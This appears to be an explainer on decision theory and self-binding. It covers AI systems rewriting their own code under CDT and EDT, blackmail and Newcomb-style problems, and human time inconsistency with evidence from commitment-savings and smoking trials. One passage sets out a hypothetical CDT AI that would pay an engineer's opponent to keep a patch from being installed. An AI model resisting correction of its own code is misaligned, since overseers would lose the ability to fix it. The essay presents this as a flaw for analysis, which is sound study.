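Soares and Fallenstein use blackmail to show how much money an agent can lose because of the date. In the basic case, a researcher obtains the source code of an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. He builds a virus that would crash the market, costing him and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, during which the system can stop it by wiring him $100 million. He is honest, predicts the system perfectly from its code, and is so risk-averse that he will release the virus only if he is confident the system will pay.

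After the release, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so a CDT system pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the system could have edited itself before he took the code, it would have made itself refuse, and he would have read the new code and not released the virus.

In the Retro Blackmail problem, the researcher gets the code first:

1. The researcher obtains the system's original code.
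2. The system, which knows this, has a chance to edit itself.
3. He works out from the original code how the system will have used that chance and whether it will pay, and then decides whether to release the virus.
4. If he releases it, the system pays or refuses.

A system inclined to edit itself to refuse every such demand would lose nothing, because the researcher would find that inclination in the original code and would not release his virus. A CDT system still declines to make the edit. It assumes that the researcher's prediction is determined by a separate instance of itself, the one he reasons about when he reads the original code, and that its own choice has no influence on that instance.

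| What the instance he reasons about does | System installs the patch | System declines the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the patch, so he releases no virus | $0 | $0 |
| Declines the patch, so he releases the virus | −$150 million | −$100 million |

If the other instance installs the patch, the system's choice makes no difference. If the other instance declines, the system is $50 million worse off with the patch. According to CDT, the patch can only hurt, so the system leaves itself as it is, the researcher releases the virus, and the system pays him $100 million.

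The system would even pay to keep the patch out. Suppose an engineer is about to install it, and let *q* be the probability the system assigns to the other instance declining. The system expects to lose $150*q* million with the patch and $100*q* million without it, so it would pay up to $50*q* million to stop the engineer. Soares and Fallenstein note that, depending on how the system draws its causal diagram, it can consistently set *q* at 1. It would then pay $49 million to stop the engineer and another $100 million to the researcher, losing $149 million where a system that welcomed the patch would have lost nothing.

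An earlier chance to install the patch wouldn't help as long as the researcher works from the system's original code. The system would again reason that its edit changes only itself and not the instance he reads about. Given the same facts, an agent that reasons logically about its algorithm would conclude that the other instance is running the same program on the same question, and so will make the same decision about the patch. It would therefore expect no virus if it installs the patch.

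The result depends on the researcher not looking at the code again. If he might read the edited code before releasing the virus, the patch could deter him. Let *v* be the chance that he checks, and set *q* at 1. The patch then saves $100 million with probability *v* and costs an extra $50 million otherwise, so a CDT system installs it when *v* is above one third. A system that could publish its new code and be sure he would read it would therefore install the patch.

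Someone who is content to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem has little reason to be persuaded by Retro Blackmail, which applies the same reasoning to a choice about code, with higher stakes. But the case works well against the suggestion Soares and Fallenstein were answering, that designers of an AI system needn't work out the right decision theory because a capable system would find and repair the faults in its own. A CDT system evaluates repairs using CDT, so it will fix how it handles future predictions but defend how it handles old ones. Anyone who kept a copy of its original code could exploit this weakness years later.

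### Does the formula always hold?

Arbital offers its formula only as what the procedure "in general" comes to, and there are several ways for it to fail.

If nobody examined the program before 7am, or nobody who did will ever deal with it, the clause about older correlations never applies, and plain LDT does equally well by the program's own standard. If the plain version is also shorter or less likely to contain mistakes, a CDT agent should prefer it. The clause is worth only $1,000 for each 6am scan the program expects to face in Newcomb's problem, so it might not be worth much effort to write. An agent with retro-blackmailers in its future would put more effort into it.

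A CDT agent would not hand over to a plain LDT successor when old scans matter, even though LDT agents make more money on such problems. When the CDT agent compares successors at 7am, it holds the result of the 6am scan fixed, and whatever that result is, the LDT successor comes out $1,000 behind. An agent that gave weight to how well LDT agents tend to do, regardless of what its own act would cause, would already have stopped using CDT.

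The formula also assumes that other parties respond to what the successor does and not to how it chooses. If a CDT agent expected the predictor who rewards alphabetical decision-making to inspect it after 7am, it might well install that rule. Son-of-CDT would then be nothing like LDT. In general, Son-of-CDT is whatever program has the best effects given what the agent believes about its surroundings when it writes the program, and it may have no short description.

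Robert Nozick once suggested averaging the causal and evidential values of an act. An agent that isn't sure CDT is right could use such an average to choose its successor, giving weight *w* to the evidential value and 1 − *w* to the causal one. For a 6am scan, installing one-boxing gains $979,000 evidentially and loses $1,000 causally, so the agent will install it if *w* is above about 0.1%. In Retro Blackmail, with *q* at 1, the patch gains $100 million evidentially and loses $50 million causally, so the agent accepts it only if *w* is above one third. An agent with *w* at 10% would write a successor that neither a pure CDT agent nor a pure EDT agent would write, one that takes one box after every scan but still pays the retro-blackmailer.

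Bargaining poses a further difficulty. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the other player rejects the split, both get nothing. A CDT agent will accept $1, because $1 is more than nothing. According to Arbital, an LDT agent that knows its opponent's code can be expected to leave a CDT agent with only $1, whichever of them makes the proposal. If the LDT agent settled its terms by studying the original CDT agent, the successor will treat those terms as a fact about the past and give in too. Some people therefore suppose that all descendants of CDT agents are easy to exploit.

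But a CDT agent affects which other agents come to exist in many ways, for instance by hiring an engineer, and it is hard to say which of them count as its descendants. A bargainer that demanded harsh terms from all of them might have to demand the same from nearly everyone. A successor could also hide its origin. The weakness therefore exists only against a bargainer who set terms based on the original agent's code and can recognize its successor.

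### Why EDT is unstable too

An EDT agent can handle scans made before it edits itself, because editing itself at 7am to take one box is good evidence about what a predictor saw at 6am. It has trouble when it learns something that stops its choice from being evidence about the prediction.

In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in the larger box only if she expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because leaving the $1,000 would give it no new evidence about money it can already see. Before looking, it would have chosen to commit itself to leaving the $1,000.

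Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem lets us put a dollar value on binding. An AI system has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal there that would cost the system $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the system would pay him $100 million after receiving a message from him. He sends the message if there is no scandal and he predicts payment, or if there is a scandal and he predicts refusal. In the message, he explains all this and asks for the money.

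| | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| No scandal (99.6%) | −$100 million | $0 |
| Scandal (0.4%) | −$150 million | −$150 million |
| Expected result | −$100.2 million | −$0.6 million |

Once the message arrives, an EDT system reasons that if it pays there is no scandal, and if it refuses there is one. It would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays, although paying doesn't prevent a scandal. Before the message arrives, the same system would give up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refuse. A CDT system refuses without needing to bind itself.

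EDT agents therefore have a reason to rewrite themselves, and their successors' decisions also depend on when the successors were written. A CDT agent's successor decides based on which events had already happened when it was written, whereas an EDT agent's successor decides based on what its author had already learned by then.

### Different starting points, different end points

The successors of the CDT and EDT agents behave differently in a problem called counterfactual mugging. An honest predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads she pays the agent $10,000 if she predicted that it would give her $100 on tails, and on tails she asks for the $100. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 before the toss, but an agent that has already seen tails gains nothing by paying. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a forum post on the reasons for adopting updateless decision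 theory (UDT), works out what each successor would do. UDT is the rule that one should act on the policy that looks best from one's prior beliefs. Suppose an agent rewrote itself at 7am, before hearing of any coin, and the predictor now says that the coin came up tails and that she made her prediction at 6am. The CDT agent's successor keeps its $100 because the rewrite can't have caused the prediction. The EDT agent's successor can still pay, since the rewrite was evidence of what she had predicted. If she had asked for the money before the rewrite, the rewrite would have given neither agent a reason to pay.

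Suppose the CDT agent's successor and the EDT agent's successor both value only money, and someone offers each a free conversion to the other's procedure. Both refuse, even though they can agree on every fact about the predictor and her record. The CDT agent's successor calculates that converting would cost it $1,000 for every 6am scan, while the EDT agent's successor expects that converting would cost it $979,000 on the same scan.

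Some people infer that decision procedures are more like values than factual beliefs, so agents could become arbitrarily intelligent without coming to share one. The fact that a procedure is stable doesn't support much of a conclusion, because even arbitrary procedures can be stable. Arbital gives the example of an agent that chooses alphabetically, which would keep its procedure because "Alphabetical Decision Theory" comes before "Causal" and "Logical". The 6am scan shows something more interesting, which is that agents who want the same things and start from rules with serious defenders can still settle on different procedures.

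This doesn't show how often the two successors will disagree. People with different prior probabilities usually come to agree as evidence accumulates, unless one of them has ruled something out altogether. Decision procedures might likewise fall into a few broad classes, with nearly all real agents in one of them, but nobody has shown this. If most predictors rely on recent information, the two successors will agree about most predictors. They could still disagree about the kitten and the parasite, where an EDT agent might refuse to make itself into an agent that pets kittens, because wanting to would be a sign of infection.

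CDT itself can also give an agent a reason to choose as if it could still influence a past prediction. If predictors work by running simulations, an agent that seems to be facing the boxes may itself be the simulation, and then its choice helps cause what goes into the real box. *Disentangling four motivations* says this reasoning could work even for an agent that never had a chance to rewrite itself, but that it is hard to rely on. To predict what a paperclip-loving agent will do, a predictor could simulate an agent that is the same except that it loves staplers. The simulated agent would have no reason to earn paperclips for anybody, so a CDT agent that knew this would again treat the prediction as outside its control. A simplified simulation might also choose differently from the full agent.

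## How do agents with time-inconsistent preferences bind their later selves?

Time inconsistency is enough to give an agent a reason to bind its later self, even if nobody is predicting or copying it. People are often time-inconsistent when they plan to start saving next month or to quit smoking after the weekend. The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out which agents have this problem and what they can do about it.

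### When plans stay stable

Strotz imagined someone who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period of years and picks the plan that looks best today. If today is date τ, the value of a plan is

Σₜ λ(t − τ) · uₜ

Here uₜ is the satisfaction the plan provides at date *t*, and the discount function λ weights each date by how far away it is. As time passes, the satisfactions stay the same, but every future date gets closer, so its weight changes.

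Strotz proved that the person is certain to keep to the plan only if the weights fall at a constant rate, so that λ(d) = k^d for some fixed number *k*. Each passing year then multiplies every future weight by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will choose the same division in 1957. Strotz called this the "harmony case". Under any other discount function, the person may later reject the plan even if nothing unexpected happens.

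Impatience alone doesn't make an agent want to bind its later self. For example, an agent might halve the value of a reward for each day it has to wait. If it is offered either $100 on day 10 or $150 on day 11, then on day 0 the $100 is worth about 10 cents to it and the $150 about 7 cents. On day 10 they are worth $100 and $75. The agent prefers the $100 by the same ratio of four to three on every day, so it never wants to stop itself from taking the $100.

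Strotz also distinguished two reasons for giving a date more or less weight. He might care about drinking champagne next September 26 because of how far away that day is, or because it is his birthday. The day gets closer but remains his birthday, so only weights that depend on distance can make someone abandon a plan.

### Present bias

Economists often describe such agents with the β-δ model ("beta-delta"). On day *t*, the agent values a stream of rewards at

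uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

The number δ discounts at a constant rate, as in the harmony case. The number β, between 0 and 1, further discounts everything that isn't happening now. An agent with β below 1 is present-biased.

Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, let utility equal dollars, and make the same offer again.

| Judged on | $100 on day 10 | $150 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50 | 75 |
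| Day 10 | 100 | 75 |

On day 0, both rewards lie in the future, so β halves both and the agent prefers to wait for the $150. On day 10, β halves only the $150, so the agent prefers the $100. If it foresees this on day 0, it will pay up to $25 immediately to make sure that it waits. On day 10, it will pay up to $25 to get out of that arrangement. This conflict arises whenever the later reward is between $100 and $200. If the later reward is more than $200, the agent still prefers to wait on day 10, and if it is less than $100, the agent prefers the earlier reward from the start.

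Present bias affects unpleasant tasks too. In an example from the economist David Laibson's lecture slides (2018), an effort of *e* causes immediate discomfort of *e*²/2 and brings a benefit of *e* later. Well in advance, the agent discounts the discomfort and the benefit equally, so it plans an effort of 1, which maximises *e* − *e*²/2. When the time comes, it discounts only the benefit, by a factor of β, so it makes an effort of β, which maximises β*e* − *e*²/2. If β is 0.5, it does half the work it had planned.

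### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

How such an agent fares depends on what it expects itself to do later. Strotz separated people who recognise the conflict from people who don't. The economist Peter Hammond and the philosopher Edward McClennen developed this distinction into three ways of choosing, called naive, sophisticated and resolute. Suppose that on day 0 the agent can exchange the whole offer for a guaranteed $120 on day 11.

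| Agent | On day 0 | On day 10 | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Keeps the offer, expecting to wait | Takes the $100 | $100 |
| Sophisticated | Exchanges it, expecting not to wait | Has no choice left | $120 |
| Resolute | Keeps the offer and plans to wait | Waits | $150 |

A naive agent picks the plan that looks best today and assumes it will follow through. Laibson's example is someone who says he will quit smoking next week, though he has failed to quit for years. A naive agent sees no need to bind its later self, so it leaves its options, incentives, decision procedure and values unchanged.

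A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose on day 10 and picks the best plan that it will actually follow, which Strotz called "consistent planning". Keeping the offer would bring $100, worth 50 on day 0, whereas the guaranteed $120 is worth 60. The agent's values and procedure are the same on both days. If it can, the agent also uses "precommitment", Strotz's term for removing an option from its later self or attaching a penalty to one. Strotz chose to receive his nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments, although he could have used the interest.

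A resolute agent adopts a plan and then acts on it. On day 10, it has the same options and payoffs as the naive agent and weights the two dates in the same way. But it decides differently, because it treats having adopted a good plan as settling what to do. Strictly speaking, it hasn't bound itself, since nothing prevents it from reconsidering.

Values can change as well. Strotz supposed that most people are born with a discount function that overvalues the near future and that parents teach them thrift. Sometimes the teaching changes their tastes, so that they discount at a constant rate and have no wish to precommit. Other people learn to act consistently without changing their tastes. They save much as the first group does, but they occasionally binge and still precommit when they get a good opportunity.

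In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that sophisticated people, who foresee their own inconsistency, procrastinate less over unpleasant tasks than naive people but can be worse at waiting for a reward. For instance, an agent with β = 0.5 can take one prize, worth $100 on day 1, $150 on day 2 or $220 on day 3. The naive agent passes up the $100 because it expects to wait for the $220, which is worth $110 to it on day 1. On day 2 it gives in and takes the $150. The sophisticated agent knows it would give in on day 2, and that $150 is worth only $75 to it on day 1, so it takes the $100 immediately and ends up with $50 less than the naive agent.

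Many people probably fall between the two, knowing that they are present-biased but underestimating how much. Suppose an agent believes its β will be 0.6. It expects to take the $100 on day 10, because the $150 will then seem worth only $90. So it signs a contract to forfeit $15 if it doesn't wait. Taking the $100 would now leave it with $85, so it expects to wait for the $150. But its β turns out to be 0.5, which makes the $150 seem worth only $75. It takes the $100 and pays the $15, ending up with $15 less than it would have had without the contract.

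### Savings accounts and smoking contracts

The model predicts that people who know they are present-biased will accept restrictions on themselves even when they get nothing else in return. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested this with a rural bank in the Philippines in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, and the bank offered 710 of them an account from which they couldn't withdraw money until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account. A second group received a similar visit encouraging them to save but wasn't offered the account, and a control group received no visit.

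Of the 710 clients, 202 (28.4%) opened the account. Before the offer, the researchers had asked everyone to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one in a month, and then between similar sums in six and seven months. Women who were impatient in the first choice but patient in the second were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account, though the result was only weakly significant. The difference for men was small and could easily have been due to chance.

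After a year, people assigned to receive the offer had increased their average savings at the bank by 411 pesos (about $8) more than the control group. The difference equals 81% of what clients had saved beforehand, but it was significant only at the 10% level. The average gain over the group that received only encouragement was not statistically significant, although people assigned to receive the offer were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all. Half of the new accounts held only the 100-peso opening deposit. Yet when 110 of the date-based accounts matured, the owners of 109 chose to lock up their money for another term.

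The effect didn't clearly last. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts*, found that after two and a half years the difference had shrunk to 33% and was no longer statistically significant. They also found that the offer gave married women more say in household decisions, so some clients may have wanted to protect their money from relatives more than from themselves.

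A trial at the same bank avoids most of this ambiguity, because its goal was quitting smoking rather than saving money that a husband could spend. In Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, bank staff approached smokers in the street and offered some of them a contract. Smokers who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got the money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Unlike the savings account, which removed an option, this contract left people free to smoke but put a price on it.

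Eleven percent of the smokers signed, and they staked an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income. Six months after the contracts ended, the bank gave everyone a surprise test with no money at stake. Between 8.9% and 14.7% of the control group passed, depending on how one counts people who weren't tested, and smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass. That is a large effect for an offer that nine in ten smokers turned down. Most clients also received weekly visits from a deposit collector, and J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the visits rather than the money. Karlan was president of a company that offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman was on its research advisory board, as the paper discloses.

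Sixty-six percent of the smokers who signed failed to quit. A fully sophisticated agent that was certain about its future temptations would never sign a contract it was going to break. Some of these smokers may have thought a one-in-three chance of quitting was worth the stake, but others had probably misjudged themselves, like the agent that expected its β to be 0.6.

*When Commitment Fails*, a paper on a later savings trial, gives more direct evidence of such misjudgment. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the trial, also titled *When Commitment Fails*, each household first received a personal savings plan lasting three to six months. Clients who chose the new account also chose their own penalty for missing payments. Savings rose substantially on average, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because their penalties were too small to outweigh the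 temptation. People who seemed to understand their own present bias were less likely to sign up, but those who did tended to set higher penalties and default less often.

Strotz thought that economists should explain why people don't bind themselves more often, which Laibson's slides list as "the commitment puzzle". This is partly because naive people expect to keep their plans, so they won't pay for a commitment device. Strotz's own explanation was that people don't know what they will want or need next year, so they also pay to keep their options open. The Philippine savings account had exceptions for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area, and would presumably have attracted fewer clients without them.

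### Personal rules

People often resist temptation without a bank or a contract. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the psychiatrist George Ainslie explained this through what he called personal rules. A person who follows such a rule treats today's choice as a precedent. If they give in today, they lose confidence that they will hold out next time, which gives them less reason to try.

Suppose that the $100 or $150 offer will be repeated *n* more times, and that on day 10 the agent expects to treat all the later offers as it treats this one. Taking the $100 each time is worth 100 now and 50 for each later offer, or 100 + 50*n*. Waiting for the $150 each time is worth 75 + 75*n*. The agent therefore waits if at least two more offers are coming. Its discount function, decision procedure and rewards are the same as before. It has changed only what it expects to follow from today's choice, which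 gives it a new incentive.

The incentive to keep a rule disappears if the agent can persuade itself that today doesn't count. Someone who breaks a diet on their birthday may keep to it just as well the next day, but anyone who looks hard enough can find an exception every week. Ainslie thought people who guard against this by refusing all exceptions can become compulsive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes another method, which Robert Nozick suggested in 1993. A person can come to see one extra helping of food as standing for overeating in general, and dislike it for that reason. Nozick called the value that an act gets from what it represents "symbolic utility". Unlike Ainslie's dieter, who refuses the helping because of what it would lead to, Nozick's dieter would refuse it even if it led to nothing, so Nozick's method changes what the person values.

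### Intentions and the resolute agent

The philosopher Michael Bratman, writing from the 1980s onward, gave intentions a larger role. People achieve complicated things by deciding in advance what they will do and not constantly reconsidering. On his view, according to the Stanford entry, a rational planner keeps to a plan unless there is some problem with it, and also considers how it will regard the choice once the plan is over. An agent that spends each month's retirement contribution on a small treat will eventually regret it. Because that regret is foreseeable and not misguided, the agent should keep saving, even in a month when it would prefer the treat.

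One objection is that the resolute agent acts against its present preference. On day 10, it values the $100 at 100 and the $150 at 75, but it still waits for the $150. Strotz thought it irrational to follow an old plan just because it used to be the best one. He regarded a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", and compared them to brothers who take turns controlling the family estate. The brother in charge today would like to bind his successors, but his wish gives them no reason to obey him.

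McClennen, like Gauthier, replies that an act is rational if it comes from the way of deliberating that serves the agent best. This is a good argument against sophisticated agents that pay to bind themselves. Suppose an agent can pay $5 out of its eventual reward to have a bank lock in the later payment. On day 10 the sophisticated agent has $145 coming, while the resolute one has $150. Both the day 0 self and the day 10 self do better if the agent is resolute. But when there is no lock to buy, a sophisticated agent takes the $100 on day 10, which is better than waiting by that day's weights. The reply then works only if the day 0 weights are the ones that matter.

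Bratman can appeal to how the agent will later see its choice. On day 11, the agent that waited has $150 and no reason for regret, while the agent that took the $100 will probably wish it had waited. His test also explains why many people who approve of resisting temptation balk at drinking Kavka's toxin. Someone who collects the million without drinking the toxin seems to have nothing to regret. McClennen agrees with Gauthier that the person should drink it anyway, and critics count this against them.

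In work from 2014 and 2018, Bratman moved away from the idea that a rational agent acts against its preferences. He proposed that when an agent ought to keep to its plan, it may also be under rational pressure to change its current preference. If it does, the objection that it acts against its preferences no longer applies, but resoluteness has then changed what the agent values as well as how it decides.

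Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans are so important. Someone who takes a break from writing a memo can always surf the web for one more second without missing the deadline, but can't do so forever. They don't need to decide in advance when to stop, as long as they stop at some acceptable point, even though one more second would have been pleasant. This works well for temptations made of many tiny steps, but is less helpful on day 10, when a single choice determines the outcome.

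Strotz doubted that anyone could settle which of a person's selves should prevail, but he suggested trusting Mr. Smith in 1955 to divide his money between the Mr. Smith of 1960 and the Mr. Smith of 1970, and letting him make the division binding. Strotz worried more about Mr. Smith's choices between the present and the future. In the β-δ model, β reduces the value of 1960 and 1970 by the same factor when Mr. Smith compares them from 1955, so it doesn't affect how he divides the money.

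### What would a present-biased agent write for its successor?

Locks, penalties and personal rules each deal with one kind of temptation, but an agent that could rewrite itself completely could deal with all of them at once. It would write whichever successor does best by the weights it gives to present and future outcomes at the time of writing. That successor need not discount at a constant rate, even though an agent that does so keeps its plans and never needs binding.

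If it rewrites itself on day *s*, it wants the policy that maximises

Σₜ λ(t − s) · uₜ

for all dates from *s* onward, with *s* fixed. Left alone, the agent would replace *s* with the current date every morning. The rewrite stops this by turning weights that depended on distance into weights that belong to particular dates, like the weight Strotz gave to his birthday.

If the agent with β at 0.5 and δ at 1 rewrites itself on day 0, its successor gives day 0 a weight of 1 and every later day a weight of 0.5. On day 10, the successor waits for $150 instead of taking $100, because it values them at 75 and 50, just as the original agent did. But if someone offers it $100 on day 0 or $150 on day 1, it takes the $100, because it values them at 100 and 75. A successor that discounted at a constant rate with δ at 1 would wait both times, and by the original agent's weights it would lose 25 on day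 0. The original agent wants to start being patient tomorrow, and Strotz noticed the same wish in people who resolve to save "starting next month" and in the US Army's practice of giving volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted.

In the β-δ model, the special treatment of day 0 affects only choices made on that day, because all later days have equal weight. With other discount functions, the effect fades but never disappears. In one form of hyperbolic discounting, a reward *d* days away has a weight of 1/(1 + *d*). The table gives the smallest payment tomorrow for which an agent who discounts this way would give up $100 today.

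| Day of the choice | Agent that never rewrote itself | Successor written on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | $200 | $200 |
| Day 10 | $200 | About $109 |
| Day 100 | $200 | About $101 |

The successor becomes more patient as more time passes after day 0. An agent with a constant discount rate would ask for the same payment on all three days, so it could not do what the author wants on every one of them.

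The successor has no reason to change its weights again, because any other set would do worse when judged by its current ones. It also wouldn't want a locked savings account to control itself. Ashraf and colleagues point out that people whose discounting depends on fixed dates don't reverse their preferences, and so don't demand commitment. The successor can also avoid the drawback of a rigid lock, because its author can write a policy that waits for the $150 unless the successor needs the money for a hospital bill.

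But the successor's weights still depend on the date of the rewrite, much as the code of a CDT program that rewrites itself at 7am still contains that time. Suppose two agents start with a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1, but one can rewrite itself on day 0 and the other only on day 5. Each can have $100 on day 5 or $150 on day 6. The agent that rewrote itself on day 0 waits for the $150. The other writes a successor that is patient only from day 6 onward, and takes the $100.

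## Do the two kinds of agent bind themselves for the same reason?

A present-biased agent and a CDT agent both write successors that carry the date of writing. When they cannot rewrite themselves, each will pay to fix a later choice in advance, and each will later pay to get out of the arrangement. These similarities make it natural to treat the two agents as having the same problem, as the wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* does. It introduces its subject with people who discount the future hyperbolically and defines dynamic inconsistency as having conflicting desires over time.

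But a CDT agent on its way to Newcomb's problem doesn't obviously have conflicting desires. Today it wants as much money as possible, and tomorrow it will want the same.

### Is the reversal real?

Yudkowsky presents this point as a defence a causal decision theorist could offer. Ulysses has himself tied up because he expects his ranking of outcomes to reverse, whereas the CDT agent expects its ranking to stay the same. Both before and after the predictor examines it, the agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 and $1,000 to nothing. It gives up the extra $1,000 only because doing so will lead the predictor to fill the opaque box.

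The agent reverses its ranking of acts once the predictor has finished. On this defence, the reversal is "illusory" because deciding to take one box has different effects before and after that point.

Ulysses's reason for binding himself still holds if the binding is secret, but the CDT agent's does not. The ropes restrain him whether or not the Sirens know about them. If a CDT agent hid its commitment from the predictor, the predictor would expect it to take both boxes and would leave the opaque one empty. The agent would then take only the empty box and get nothing, when it could have had $1,000 by staying free to take both.

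### McClennen's game

A game that McClennen published in 1985 falls between the two cases. Row first chooses D or No-D, and Column then chooses U or No-U. Playing No-D amounts to trusting Column, and playing U amounts to taking advantage of Row. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

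Whatever Row does, Column gets 1 more by playing U. Row can see this, so it plays D and gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get from No-D. Both players end up with 2, although they could have had 4 and 3. In a Prisoner's Dilemma each player is tempted to defect, but here Row would willingly play No-D if it expected Column to play No-U. McClennen concludes that Column's own habit of maximising causes its problem.

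Suppose Column can give up 0.2 of its payoff to bind itself to No-U. If Row knows that Column has done so, Row plays No-D and Column gets 2.8 instead of 2. Like Ulysses, Column is restricting its later self. But Column does so to change Row's move, and it prefers 4 to 3 both when it binds itself and when its turn comes.

The payment therefore has to convince Row as well as restrain Column. If Row doesn't believe in the commitment, it plays D, and Column gets its worst payoff, 1, minus what it paid. A private resolution could leave Column in this position, but it would be enough for Ulysses if he could be sure of keeping it. Yudkowsky adds that Column would do better with a conditional commitment, which binds it to No-U only if Row plays No-D. Row would then get 4 for trusting Column and 2 for not trusting it, and Column would have some protection if Row played D anyway.

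Like Column, a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem binds itself to change what someone else does. The only difference is that Newcomb's predictor reads minds, so the agent can influence her with a resolution that nobody else could check.

### Does it matter when the agent decides?

Yudkowsky doesn't accept the defence, because Newcomb's predictor foresees late decisions as well as early ones. He calls a problem time-invariant if the outcome depends on what the agent does and when it acts, but not on when it decided. He takes paying to decide early in such a problem as a sign of inconsistency. By this test the CDT agent is inconsistent, even though its ranking of outcomes never changes. McClennen's game may not be time-invariant, because nothing in it guarantees that Row can foresee a decision Column hasn't yet made.

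The result depends on what counts as a difference between deciding early and deciding late. Yudkowsky compares three answers using Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Soda. In Newcomb's Soda, an EDT agent would bind itself to vanilla ice cream before drinking the soda but choose chocolate afterwards.

| Early and late decisions differ if they differ in | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Soda |
|---|---|---|
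| What they cause | Timing matters | Timing doesn't matter |
| What they are evidence of | Timing doesn't matter | Timing matters |
| What the agent ends up with | Timing doesn't matter | Timing doesn't matter |

Each agent is consistent by the standard its theory's supporters would choose, which counts only causes for CDT and only evidence for EDT. Both agents are inconsistent by Yudkowsky's preferred standard, which compares outcomes.

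He also tried the two problems, with the accuracy set at 90% in each, on four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla, though one said chocolate at first. In both problems, the three one-boxers chose what they would have wanted to commit themselves to. Four people are too few to show much about people in general, but their answers count against Nozick's idea that people average the causal and evidential values of an act. In both problems the evidential values differ by $799,000 and the causal values by $1,000 in the other direction, so any weighting that favours taking one box must also favour chocolate.

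Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm "reflectively inconsistent" if an agent that uses it wishes it had a different one. This broader term is close to the opposite of "self-recommending". It covers both Ulysses and a CDT agent awaiting Newcomb's problem, so it doesn't help explain why each of them wants to change.

### A government with a fixed objective

Economists study a similar problem that doesn't require a highly accurate predictor. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) imagined a government that has a fixed objective and knows exactly what its policies will do. They called its policy consistent if its choice at each date is the best one, given what everyone has already done and that it will choose the same way in future. They showed that a consistent policy is usually not the best policy.

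With two periods, the reason is simple. What people do in the first period, x₁, depends partly on the policy they expect in the second, π₂. By the time the government sets π₂, people have already acted, so it ignores the effect of π₂ on x₁. The best plan takes this effect into account. The two approaches agree only if

(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on the objective) = 0

Suppose the government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, but would rather put up expensive dams than leave existing houses unprotected. People who know this build there, and the government then builds the dams. If they had been sure it would refuse, they would have stayed away. Patents raise the same problem, but with a promise instead of a threat. The prospect of a patent encourages people to invent things, but once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it is more efficient.

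Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. In their model, the government can push unemployment below its natural rate only by creating more inflation than people expected. For illustration, let the natural rate be 5% and let each point of unexpected inflation lower unemployment by one point. The government wants to minimise 4*u* + *x*², where *u* is unemployment and *x* is inflation, both in percentage points. Once people have formed their expectations, the government's best choice is 2% inflation, whatever they expect.

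| | Inflation | Unemployment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government has bound itself to zero inflation | 0% | 5% | 20 |
| People expect zero, but the government is free | 2% | 3% | 16 |
| People expect a free government to choose 2% | 2% | 5% | 24 |

A government that could surprise people would reduce its loss to 16, just as an agent that fooled the predictor would get $1,001,000. But people anticipate this and expect 2% inflation, so the government gets the inflation without any fall in unemployment. It would do better to bind itself to zero inflation. It judges inflation and unemployment by the same formula throughout. The problem is that it can influence people's expectations only before they form them.

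Kydland and Prescott stress that the government considers the effects of each decision on the entire future, so it isn't short-sighted. They contrast this with a case the economist Robert Pollak studied in 1968, in which successive generations have different preferences. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result doesn't require a greedy government or citizens with conflicting goals, and that it holds even if all households have identical tastes. Kydland and Prescott later found the same pattern in taxation. If a government recalculates the best tax plan after the first period, taking past decisions as given, the new plan contradicts the old one.

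The public also doesn't have to be as accurate as Newcomb's predictor. Kydland and Prescott argue that people need to predict policy only to some extent. This makes their case better evidence than Newcomb's problem for the claim that agents with stable values can have a practical reason to bind themselves.

### When only information changes

In counterfactual mugging, an agent can abandon its best plan simply because it learns something. Omega, a perfect predictor, asks the agent for $10 if a fair coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid on heads. These sums come from *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), using payments of $100 and $10,000.

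Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. CDT and EDT agents would both commit in advance to paying if they could. Once they have seen heads, both refuse, while a UDT agent pays.

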